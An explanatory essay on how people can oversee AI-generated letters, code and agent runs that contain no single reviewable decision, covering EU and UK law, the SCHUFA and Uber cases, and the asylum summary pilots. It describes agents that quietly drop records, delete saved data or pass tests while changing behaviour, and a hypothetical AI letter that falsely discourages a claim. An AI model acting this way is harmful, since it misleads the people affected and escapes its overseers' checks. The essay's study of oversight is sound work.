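# Human oversight of AI-generated text, code and agent work that contains no single decision to review

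## What is human oversight, and when does an output contain no decision?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, judge what it does and can change or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and chatbot makers tell users to check important answers. Oversight suits systems that give one short answer, such as a credit score or a diagnosis, because a person can accept or reject the answer before it affects the applicant or patient.

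Much of what AI systems now produce, such as letters, summaries and software, contains no single decision to review. Some systems are agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database, and a single task may run for two hours. An organisation can still put a person in charge of such work, but it is much less clear what that person should look at, and when.

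The usual slogan for oversight, "human in the loop", is confusing partly because it comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises a consequential act; and to machine learning, where people's feedback trains the model. Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's request may be doing all three at once.

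### Three forms of oversight

The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three oversight arrangements. Under human-in-the-loop oversight, a person approves each item before it takes effect. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, a person monitors the system as it runs and steps in when something looks wrong. Under human-in-command oversight, people set limits on what the system may do and review the results. *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the guidelines' definition of human-in-the-loop oversight as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, which presupposes that the work consists of decisions.

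In a hypothetical benefits agency, officials decide the claims. An AI system drafts 10,000 explanatory letters a day, writes code for the case system, and runs an agent that updates claimants' records.

If the agency wants a person to approve every letter and allows two minutes for each, it needs 333 hours of reading a day, or 48 people working seven hours each on nothing else. Two minutes is barely enough to read a letter, let alone open the claimant's file. At ten minutes a letter, the agency needs about 240 people. Monitoring, in which an engineer watches a live log of the agent's changes with a stop button to hand, takes less staff time. It takes even less for managers to forbid the system to send certain kinds of letter, read a few hundred letters a month, and withdraw the system if they dislike what they find.

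The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides the same range into four levels. A human approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or observes while the agent works and may audit it afterwards. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. It also lists sending communications among the irreversible actions for which an organisation might require human approval. Both positions are sensible, but they conflict for each of the 10,000 communications the benefits agency sends a day.

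In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) count it as an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The button helps only if the engineer notices the problem in time to use it.

### "Meaningful" and "effective"

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines meaningful oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) as "active involvement" that makes the system's decisions better. A formality or a symbolic gesture does not count. The EDPS says effective oversight has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable.

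Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, is one of the EDPS's examples of oversight that met neither test. The system compared tax data with the income welfare claimants had reported and generated debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without checking them properly because management had set volume targets. Following earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists four things an overseer needs: a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The Robodebt staff lacked the last of these, which the EDPS blames on their managers' priorities.

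The EDPS says these definitions are for systems that decide, and it concentrates on the period when an operator can review an output before it takes effect. It also says it is not offering a legal interpretation. "Effective" applies fairly easily to the agency's letters, since a letter can do harm and a reviewer can prevent it. "Meaningful" is harder to apply, because when a reviewer corrects a paragraph in an explanatory letter, it is unclear whose decision has improved.

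A reviewer with time and authority is still prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists of varying experience read mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were incorrect. Mitchell and colleagues report that people mistake a fluent style or the presence of citations in generated text for a sign of accuracy.

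Approval fatigue is the decline in attention after many requests for approval, most of them harmless. In a test that Anthropic describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers of its coding agent refused a planted dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after fifty or more requests.

### What a loan refusal has and a letter lacks

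A decision point is a moment when one of a few defined outcomes is about to take effect and someone can still change it. For example, when a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, the bank can approve or deny it, and a reviewer can check the application against the bank's lending policy. A refusal takes effect only when the bank issues it, and until then the bank can easily change its mind. If the bank lets the model decide without meaningful human involvement, that is automated decision-making, though courts have their own interpretations of what counts as a decision.

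A letter, a code change and an agent's run of actions are open-ended outputs. Each may have many acceptable forms, and none is a choice from a fixed list.

The agency could explain a late payment adequately in thousands of different letters. A loan officer who overturns a refusal grants the loan, but a reviewer who rejects one letter has not chosen another. So reviewers do more than accept or reject. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of how novice software engineering students oversee generative AI, the students edited the output, rewrote their instructions to the AI, asked it for clarification, or discarded the result. A reviewer who edits may still miss the fault, but a form that offered only "accept" and "reject" would have recorded very little of what these students did.

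There is also no one standard to check against, even for code. Programmers write unit tests, small automatic checks that a piece of code returns the expected result, but *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that these tests are a proxy for correctness, scale poorly in real projects, and may not suit the task or the expertise of the person checking. For a web page, the paper suggests showing the person the page instead.

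Software can pass all of its tests and still do the wrong thing. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* by making 500 changes to working software, each of which altered a documented behaviour while the project's existing tests still passed. In one example, they changed the code that scored answers to look for similar meaning instead of an exact match. The code still produced scores, but they measured something different. Sun and colleagues planted these changes deliberately, so the number doesn't indicate how often real agents make them.

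Letters, code changes and agent runs also differ in when they take effect. The agency posts a letter on Monday, the claimant reads it on Thursday, and she may act on it over the following weeks. An engineer merges a code change (accepts it into the main version of the software) in the morning, and it first affects a claimant at the end of the month, when a record meets an unusual condition. An agent's actions take effect throughout its run. Its trajectory, the full sequence of what it read, wrote, called and changed, is complete only after it has made all its changes.

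The agency can set up permission prompts, which require a person's approval before the agent takes an action. These split the run into many small decision points, which helps if the danger lies in a single action, but often it comes from several actions together. For example, an agent told to clear up duplicate records might search for matching names, compare birth dates, copy an address from one record to another, and archive the older record. An official could have good reason to approve each step and still end up merging the records of two different people.

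The contrast between outputs that contain a decision and outputs that don't is one of degree. An agency can require someone to press "send" or "merge" on any output, and pressing the button is a decision of a kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and in those terms the button controls execution. It gives the reviewer a moment to step in, but no short list of outcomes to choose from and no standard to judge by. By the time the button appears, the draft already reflects choices about what to mention, what to leave out and how discouraging to sound.

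### Choices inside the text

The problem is easiest to see when an AI tool leaves something out. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the tool as an aid to officials, who decide the claims themselves, so formally the tool decides nothing. But if an official works from the summary, a statement it omits may play no part in the decision. A legal opinion reported in March 2026 by EIN, a British source of immigration law news, rests on the point that the Home Office's tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do more than index existing text.

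In the Home Office's pilot of AI summaries of asylum interviews, specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a Home Office answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Of the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the tool went into general use in April 2026 and that 45 of 203 summaries (22%) failed a Home Office check. The ministry has not published its marking form, so the two failure rates may not measure the same thing, and outsiders cannot tell whether a summary failed for misspelling a town or for omitting an account of torture.

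An omission is also harder to find than a false statement, which at least appears on the page. To find an omission, the official has to read the transcript, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Code and agent runs also contain hidden choices. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from an analysis, which changes the population the analysis describes. In another of their examples, an agent tidying up at the end of a session risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. Such choices can be reasonable, but the user may still want to know about them.

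At the benefits agency, a code change that skips records with a blank income field would speed up the nightly run and might pass every test. It would also skip people with irregular work, though no official would have decided to exclude them.

### A letter about a claim that nobody made

A woman who cleans offices for twelve hours a week writes to the agency asking about a disability supplement. Under the agency's rules (also invented), people who work fewer than sixteen hours a week can receive it. The AI system drafts a polite reply that describes the supplement accurately in general terms and then adds, "As you are now in work, there would be no point in applying." She believes this incorrect statement and does not apply.

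If an official had wrongly refused her claim, the agency would have a file recording the outcome and the reason, and she would know that she had been refused. Here the agency has no record of a claim or a refusal, so its refusal rate does not change. If the same sentence goes to hundreds of people, the visible effect is a fall in applications, which a busy manager may mistake for good news.

The three forms of oversight work poorly here. A reviewer with two minutes sees a fluent letter with no obvious mistake, because finding the fault requires checking the letter against the woman's working hours and the sixteen-hour rule. A person monitoring the system sees only that a letter went out on time. A ban on statements about eligibility would have stopped this letter if enforced, but it would also have blocked the correct answer, "you can apply", which is what she wrote in to find out. A later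 review of results might find the sentence, though quite possibly in someone else's letter.

Still, the lack of a single moment of effect helps here, because the harm builds up with each week that she does not claim. If the agency finds the error a fortnight later and telephones her, it can still prevent most of the harm. It would have no such second chance if it had put a stranger's bank details in the wrong envelope.

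Without the false sentence, the reply might say only that the supplement is for people whose disability limits their work, and not mention that someone working twelve hours can qualify. Every statement in it would be true, but she may well draw the same conclusion and not apply. Some reviewers would fail that letter and others would pass it, and the agency has nothing like a lending policy to settle the disagreement. If she doesn't apply, she loses the same amount of money with either version, however a court would judge them.

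## Where does the law look for a decision, and what must a reviewer then do?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts automated decision-making. It applies only when an output is a decision about a person, a machine produced it without real human involvement, and it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. If any of these conditions is missing, the article does not apply, however much harm the output does. So the benefits agency may or may not need a human to read a letter before posting it, depending on whether a court would call the letter a decision.

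The article gives each person a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) explain in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* that regulators and most legal scholars treat this as a prohibition. An organisation therefore has to comply even if nobody objects, although the wording sounds like a right people would have to claim.

### The three conditions

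The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble gives two examples: one is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and the other is recruitment without human intervention. In both, a person asks for something and a system turns them down, so neither helps much in finding a decision in an AI-generated letter.

The word "solely" looks like a loophole, since an organisation could hire a clerk to click "confirm". European regulators tried to close it in guidelines first issued in 2017. According to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024), the guidelines require the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider information besides the machine's output. A clerk who applies the machine's profile of someone without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement. *Dutch regulator fines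 Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority went a little further in a 2025 draft, which says reviewers must have real power to overrule the system and must use it when the case calls for it.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by refusing them benefits. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but it covers effects such as losing a job opportunity or being unable to borrow.

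Even when an output meets all three conditions, an organisation may automate the decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Humans therefore have two different roles under Article 22. They can review a decision before it takes effect, which keeps it from being solely automated, or re-examine an automated decision when someone complains.

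In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would let an organisation automate a decision even where a human could have made it.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the existing article. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and closed some accounts permanently after persistently low ratings. Drivers could not earn through the platform while their accounts were deactivated. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case because the complaints came from drivers in France. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in deactivations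 that significantly affected the drivers. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automation, and the Dutch authority's published summary does not divide the sum between the two breaches.

Uber disputes the facts, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, but no court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026, the date of *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators.

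If the authority has its facts right, this was an easy case, because switching off an account is a clear-cut change and the software did it without anyone checking first. The case offers little guidance on how much checking would have been enough, or on outputs that don't switch anything off.

### When a score is already a decision

The EU's Court of Justice considered an output that was less obviously a decision in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

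The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The calculation was profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, so the second condition was met. For the third, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was insufficient. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

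The Court also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap. The applicant could then ask only the bank for an explanation, and the bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but it would owe no explanation under these rules because it would not have made a decision.

SCHUFA matters for generated text because the Court treated a preparatory document as the decision. Suppose an AI system at the benefits agency reads claimants' bank records and writes notes such as "probable undeclared income, recommend stopping payment". If officials stop the payment nearly every time a note recommends it, they draw strongly on the note, much as lenders drew on the score. There seems to be little reason to treat a written sentence differently from a number. The comparison would be weaker if officials checked the records and regularly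 disagreed with the notes.

SCHUFA's reasoning is harder to apply to a summary. An official may rely heavily on one of the Home Office's asylum summaries, perhaps reading nothing else, but two officials could read the same summary and reach opposite results. A low credit score left much less room for different results. The gap that worried the Court is also smaller when one ministry both produces the summary and makes the decision, because the applicant can ask it to explain both. A summary that only reports what the applicant said probably falls outside SCHUFA's reasoning. One that adds "the account is inconsistent on key dates" comes much closer to falling within it, particularly if officials tend to refuse applications after reading such a line. An omission could harm the applicant just as much, but it would be odd to call it a decision.

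The question matters less in practice for the Home Office because the judgment came after Britain left the EU. British courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it.

### Britain's version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

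Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and it is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect, whether good or bad. The parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), counts only adverse effects. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Under Article 22C, an organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the people affected about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows a minister to adjust parts of the scheme by regulation, including by declaring that a certain kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement.

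Most of the detail on what a reviewer must do comes from draft guidance published on 31 March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. This definition is so broad that the ICO treats even a streaming service's choice of which video to recommend as a decision, and excludes it only because the effect on the viewer is usually too small.

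The ICO does not treat a system as making a decision when it only applies a rule a human has already set. For example, a till makes no decision when it rejects a type of payment card the shop had already chosen not to accept. But a lettings platform that weighs someone's rental history and payment behaviour before blocking a lease has made a decision, because it evaluated the person.

It is less clear where in a chain of outputs the ICO would find the decision. In an insurance example from the ICO's *What is ADM?*, the risk score is profiling, and automated decision-making happens when the insurer bases a premium on that score without meaningful human involvement. The EU Court found a decision one step earlier, in the score. But the ICO's broad definition could cover a score too, since a score is a conclusion that influences what someone does next.

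### What the reviewer has to do

The ICO lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

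The list is not exhaustive. The ICO expects reviewers to apply it every time they make a decision about a person, and wants the organisation to record how the human took part.

The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. Designing the system carefully doesn't count as review, because the designers finish their work long before the system reaches any particular person. Typing in the data doesn't count either. In an ICO example that does count, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

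*UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the ICO's guidance uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. The draft uses "must" for the timing of the review and "should" for the five criteria and the record. An organisation that reviews decisions in time but trains its reviewers badly might argue that it has only departed from good practice. That argument looks weak, because the law requires meaningful human involvement and the criteria are the regulator's account of what that takes.

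The draft also rules out "ad hoc spot-checking", meaning that someone looks at a few decisions now and then. The ICO reasons that the decisions nobody checked had no meaningful human involvement. If the agency decided 10,000 claims by machine and an official checked 300 of them, 9,700 would still be solely automated. This is a point about how to classify each decision, and it doesn't make checking a sample unlawful or useless. In Britain the agency could still automate the 9,700 if it provided the Article 22C safeguards and respected the limits on sensitive data. Nor does the objection apply to outputs that aren't decisions, for which a sample may be the only affordable check. (What a sample can and cannot reveal is a statistical question that comes up later.)

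The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions was not final as of mid-November 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), a law firm's note from August, gave summer 2026 as the expected date for the final version, but the ICO's *Technology* page on planned guidance gives winter 2026. A statutory code of practice is due to follow in 2027, and courts will have to take it into account where relevant. The ICO's position on AI agents may well change, because in October it asked for evidence on how data protection law should apply to them, with automated decision-making as one of six themes.

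### "Decision support"

Organisations have an incentive to say that a human makes the decision, because the rules on automated decisions then don't apply. The ICO's documents conflict on how far to believe that claim.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digitised data used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", and infers that the true figure is low because people remain involved. In a survey of AI adopters that it cites, 84% of organisations said they checked automated outputs and 2% reported no oversight.

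An ICO report on recruitment, published the same day the ICO opened its consultation on the guidance, makes the inference look doubtful. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarises the report's findings from more than 30 employers. Many called their tools decision support, but the evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved and the tools were in practice deciding which candidates went forward. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical. Still, the 84% figure is self-reported, and the recruitment report gives a good reason not to accept such self-reports without checking.

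### California

California defines human involvement in similar terms. Under regulations the state completed in September 2025, the person must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. They must also analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business that uses the technology for a "significant decision" without such a person must, among other things, tell people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

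The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. The regulations are narrower in scope than the British rules. They apply only to businesses, and they define a significant decision as one that provides or denies lending or other financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The ICO instead lets the meaning of "similarly significant" depend on the person's circumstances.

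### Is the misleading letter a decision?

The benefits agency's letter told a woman who works twelve hours a week that there would be "no point in applying" for a disability supplement, although the limit is sixteen hours.

Under the ICO's draft, there is a decent case that this sentence is a decision. It states a conclusion about a particular person, the system reached it by considering what she had told the agency, and it influenced what she did. The agency might reply that the system only repeated a rule, like the till that rejects a card, but humans had set the rule at sixteen hours and the system effectively made up a stricter one.

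The sentence has no legal effect, since she is still free to apply. It could have a similarly significant effect, because she goes without the money every week, and the ICO tells organisations to consider the impact on a person's finances, including the denial of benefits. If nobody read the letter before it went out, the decision was solely automated. It probably still was if a reviewer spent two minutes on the letter without looking up her hours, because that reviewer didn't take the relevant data into account.

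The best objection to this is that the woman had made no claim, so the agency had nothing to decide and only gave her bad advice, which is a different kind of wrong. The objection is stronger under the EU's Article 22. In SCHUFA a lender acted on the score, whereas here the woman acted on a statement about herself, and the judgment doesn't settle whether that is enough for Article 22 to apply. She would also struggle to show that recipients gave up in "almost all cases", because the agency doesn't count people who decide not to apply. California's rules wouldn't help her, since the agency is a public body and welfare benefits aren't among the decisions the rules cover.

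The version of the letter that merely leaves out the sixteen-hour rule is even harder to call a decision, because it contains no conclusion about her.

If the agency accepts that statements about eligibility are decisions, it has two options in Britain. One is to have someone properly review each letter that contains such a statement before posting it. If one letter in twenty does, that makes 500 letters a day, and at ten minutes each the agency needs about 12 reviewers, compared with 240 to review every letter. The saving depends on finding the right 500, and a system that misstates the rules may also fail to flag its statements about eligibility. The ICO gives similar advice about significant effects, saying that an organisation that can't confidently tell who is affected should apply the safeguards to everyone.

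The other option is to automate the letters and provide the safeguards. The agency could print a notice on every letter saying that a computer wrote it and giving a number to call to have an official check what it says about entitlement. That would be cheap and probably worth doing anyway. It might not be enough in law, because a letter about a disability supplement may draw on health data, which brings in the tighter limits of Article 22B. The notice also relies on the woman doubting the letter, which she has no particular reason to do.

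### Green's objection

All of these rules assume that a person with enough authority and information can correct a machine. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input.

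Green argues from empirical evidence that people are bad at the job these policies give them. They defer to algorithms that are wrong, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the result worse. Green then argues that a government that wants to use a flawed system can point to the official who reviews its outputs. The review makes the system look safe without fixing anything, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

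Green would set conditions on using algorithms rather than simply remove the human. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

Lazcoz and de Hert agree that human intervention is no panacea and that it fails without governance around it, but they still want the law to require it because it makes someone answerable. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so one that relies on human review must be able to show that the review is meaningful. Lazcoz and de Hert would make this part of the data protection impact assessment, a document in which an organisation sets out a system's risks and how it will manage them, and would continue the assessment for as long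 as the system is in use. Levitina would also have organisations assess the reviewers, including their competence and performance, and warns that oversight nobody assesses could make things worse for the people affected.

These replies narrow the disagreement a good deal. Both sides want evidence that reviewers are effective, and they differ mainly over who judges it and when. An impact assessment leaves that judgement largely to the organisation that wants to use the system. Green would require the agency to produce the evidence before launch and let the public decide. That is more demanding, but it seems better for a public body that sends out 10,000 letters a day. Lazcoz and de Hert themselves note that Article 22's predecessor was rarely enforced, which gives reason to doubt that regulators will catch weak assessments afterwards.

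Another reply is that reviewers can sometimes help by using information the software lacks, even if they are no better at its task. If Uber's software flags a driver for taking a detour, for example, a reviewer may hear that the road was closed. Evidence that people are poor at correcting risk predictions is a weak guide to whether they can use a fact like that. This is a fair defence of human intervention when someone contests a decision, but it applies less well to the review of a generated letter, where the reviewer typically hears nothing from the recipient and has only the draft, the file and a couple of minutes.

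In that case, the agency could meet Green's demand for evidence fairly easily. Before launch, it could plant false statements about eligibility in some of a few hundred letters, give the letters to its reviewers, and count how many of the false statements they find with two minutes per letter and with ten. Article 22 does not expressly require the agency to run such a test.

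## What does the law require when a system only writes or acts?

The human oversight rule in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to a high-risk AI system as a whole, including whatever it writes or does, so it does not depend on finding a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies only to decisions about people. In principle, Article 14 could cover an agent's two-hour run, or a letter that a court would regard as only bad advice.

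The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

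- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button, or something similar, that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26(2) also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

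Nothing on the list requires anyone to read an output before it takes effect. Article 14 does require a prior check for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in police, migration, border and asylum work if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

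The provider of a high-risk letter-writing system could probably comply by building a screen on which an official can open any of the day's 10,000 letters, see the file behind it and withdraw it. The article doesn't specify how many letters the official should open. Opening none would hardly be effective oversight, but a regulator who wanted 300 opened a day would have to justify that number by the risks.

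### Reversing a letter someone has read

The Act does not define "override" or "reverse". Both terms are easy to apply to a loan. A bank employee overrides a recommended refusal by granting the loan, and can reverse a refusal already issued by withdrawing it. An official at the benefits agency can override a draft letter by rewriting it or throwing it away before it is posted. But once the woman who cleans offices has read that there would be "no point in applying" for the disability supplement, the agency can't undo that.

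On a narrow reading, the agency reverses the output by marking the letter as withdrawn in its files, which would be useless to the woman who received it. Under Article 14, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This supports a wider reading, in which the agency must also be able to undo the letter's effects. It would write again to tell her that she can apply, and it would backdate her claim to the day of the first letter. Only backdating restores the money she has already lost, and no software supplier can build it in because it depends on benefits law.

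The agency also has to find everyone else who received the same advice. Searching for the exact sentence won't be enough, because a generative system may have worded the advice differently for different people. One person may have read that there was "no point in applying" and another that the supplement "is intended for people who are out of work".

An agent's actions vary more in how easily they can be undone. If the agent archives the wrong record, an official can restore it. If it overwrites a record, the agency can go back to last night's backup but may lose correct changes that staff made this morning. If it emails someone's bank details to a stranger, nobody can take the email back. An engineer can undo a code change in a minute, but if that change made the nightly run skip people with a blank income field, someone still has to identify them and run their cases again.

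Stopping an agent partway through a task can do damage. Suppose an official presses the stop button after the agent has copied an address from one record to another but before it has archived the older record. The agency now has two live records that may or may not belong to the same person. The standard remedy is a database transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the provider puts the whole merge into one transaction, stopping the agent at any point during the merge leaves both records as they were. This is a sensible way to read "safe state", but it works only for changes inside the database.

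### Which systems the article covers

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a regulation postponing it entered into force six days before that. The National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body, gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

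Even then, the article will cover only high-risk systems. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits. That could cover the agency's letters, but the classification depends on the purpose the provider intended. The provider would probably say that the system explains decisions officials have already made, and that nobody intended it to evaluate the woman's eligibility, even though it did so and got it wrong. A regulator could reply, with what seems the stronger argument, that a system which answers questions about supplements is bound to make statements about eligibility.

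Most coding agents also fall outside Annex III. So do lawyers' drafting tools, because the annex's part on justice covers AI that helps courts and similar bodies research and interpret facts and law, but not AI that helps lawyers.

Under Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces, a system whose use is on the list is still not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. This applies to a system intended for a narrow procedural task, for improving work a human has already completed, for detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or for a task that only prepares for an assessment. The provider judges this for itself, but it must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market and give the document to the authorities if they ask.

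The word "preparatory" matters a great deal for a tool like the Home Office's asylum summariser. The Act doesn't bind Britain, but an EU country could buy a similar tool, and Annex III covers systems that help authorities examine asylum applications. An omission in the summary can settle the case if the official doesn't read the transcript. The provider would still say that the summary only prepares for the official's assessment. SCHUFA made a similar argument about its credit scores and lost, though under a different law.

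The exemption is narrow under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. The law firm Freshfields cites turning unstructured information into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The draft treats agents that coordinate their actions as parts of a larger system. A component can stay outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose. A provider therefore couldn't easily split a benefits system into a "drafting agent" and a "lookup agent" and claim the exemption for each.

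The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, so the provider would have a much weaker case if the summaries commented on whether an applicant's account seemed reliable.

Article 6(3) will probably still exempt many drafting tools, such as one that corrects the grammar of a refusal letter an official has written. That is reasonable, but it would be bad if the article also exempted tools whose summaries officials use in place of the evidence. The companies selling the tools will be the first to judge which ones are exempt.

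### Editorial responsibility

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, explicitly covers text, whether or not the system is high-risk. An organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificial. It does not have to disclose this if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the publication.

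Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) set a fairly high standard for the review. The review must be a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has and uses the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spelling corrections, an editorial policy, automated checks and cursory approval do not count. In one of the Commission's examples, an article needs a label because a human editor checks only its grammar after a second AI system has reviewed and edited it.

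Under the guidelines, a publisher also loses the exemption if an AI system alters the substance of an article after an editor has approved it. This rule is useful for any generated text because it ties the approval to a particular version.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission wants the public to be able to find the name and contact details of whoever holds it, whether that is an individual, a company or a job title.

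The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026. They become applicable only when the Commission formally adopts them in all EU languages, although the duty itself already applies. A voluntary code of practice was published in June. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, both the Commission and the European AI Board accept that publishers can show compliance by following the code. If a publisher signs the code, regulators will focus on whether it follows it. A publisher that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, such as by comparing its own measures with the code's.

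None of this protects the woman with the cleaning job, because the guidelines count a text as published only if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, and they exclude private correspondence. The agency would have to label or properly review the same false statement if it put it on its website, but it doesn't have to do either for a letter to her, although she is more likely to act on a letter that mentions her own job.

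Article 50(4) also doesn't require human review. A publisher can comply by adding the label instead of fact-checking the text, and at any large volume labelling is much cheaper. Any legal duty for the agency to make its website accurate would have to come from other law.

### Lawyers and invented citations

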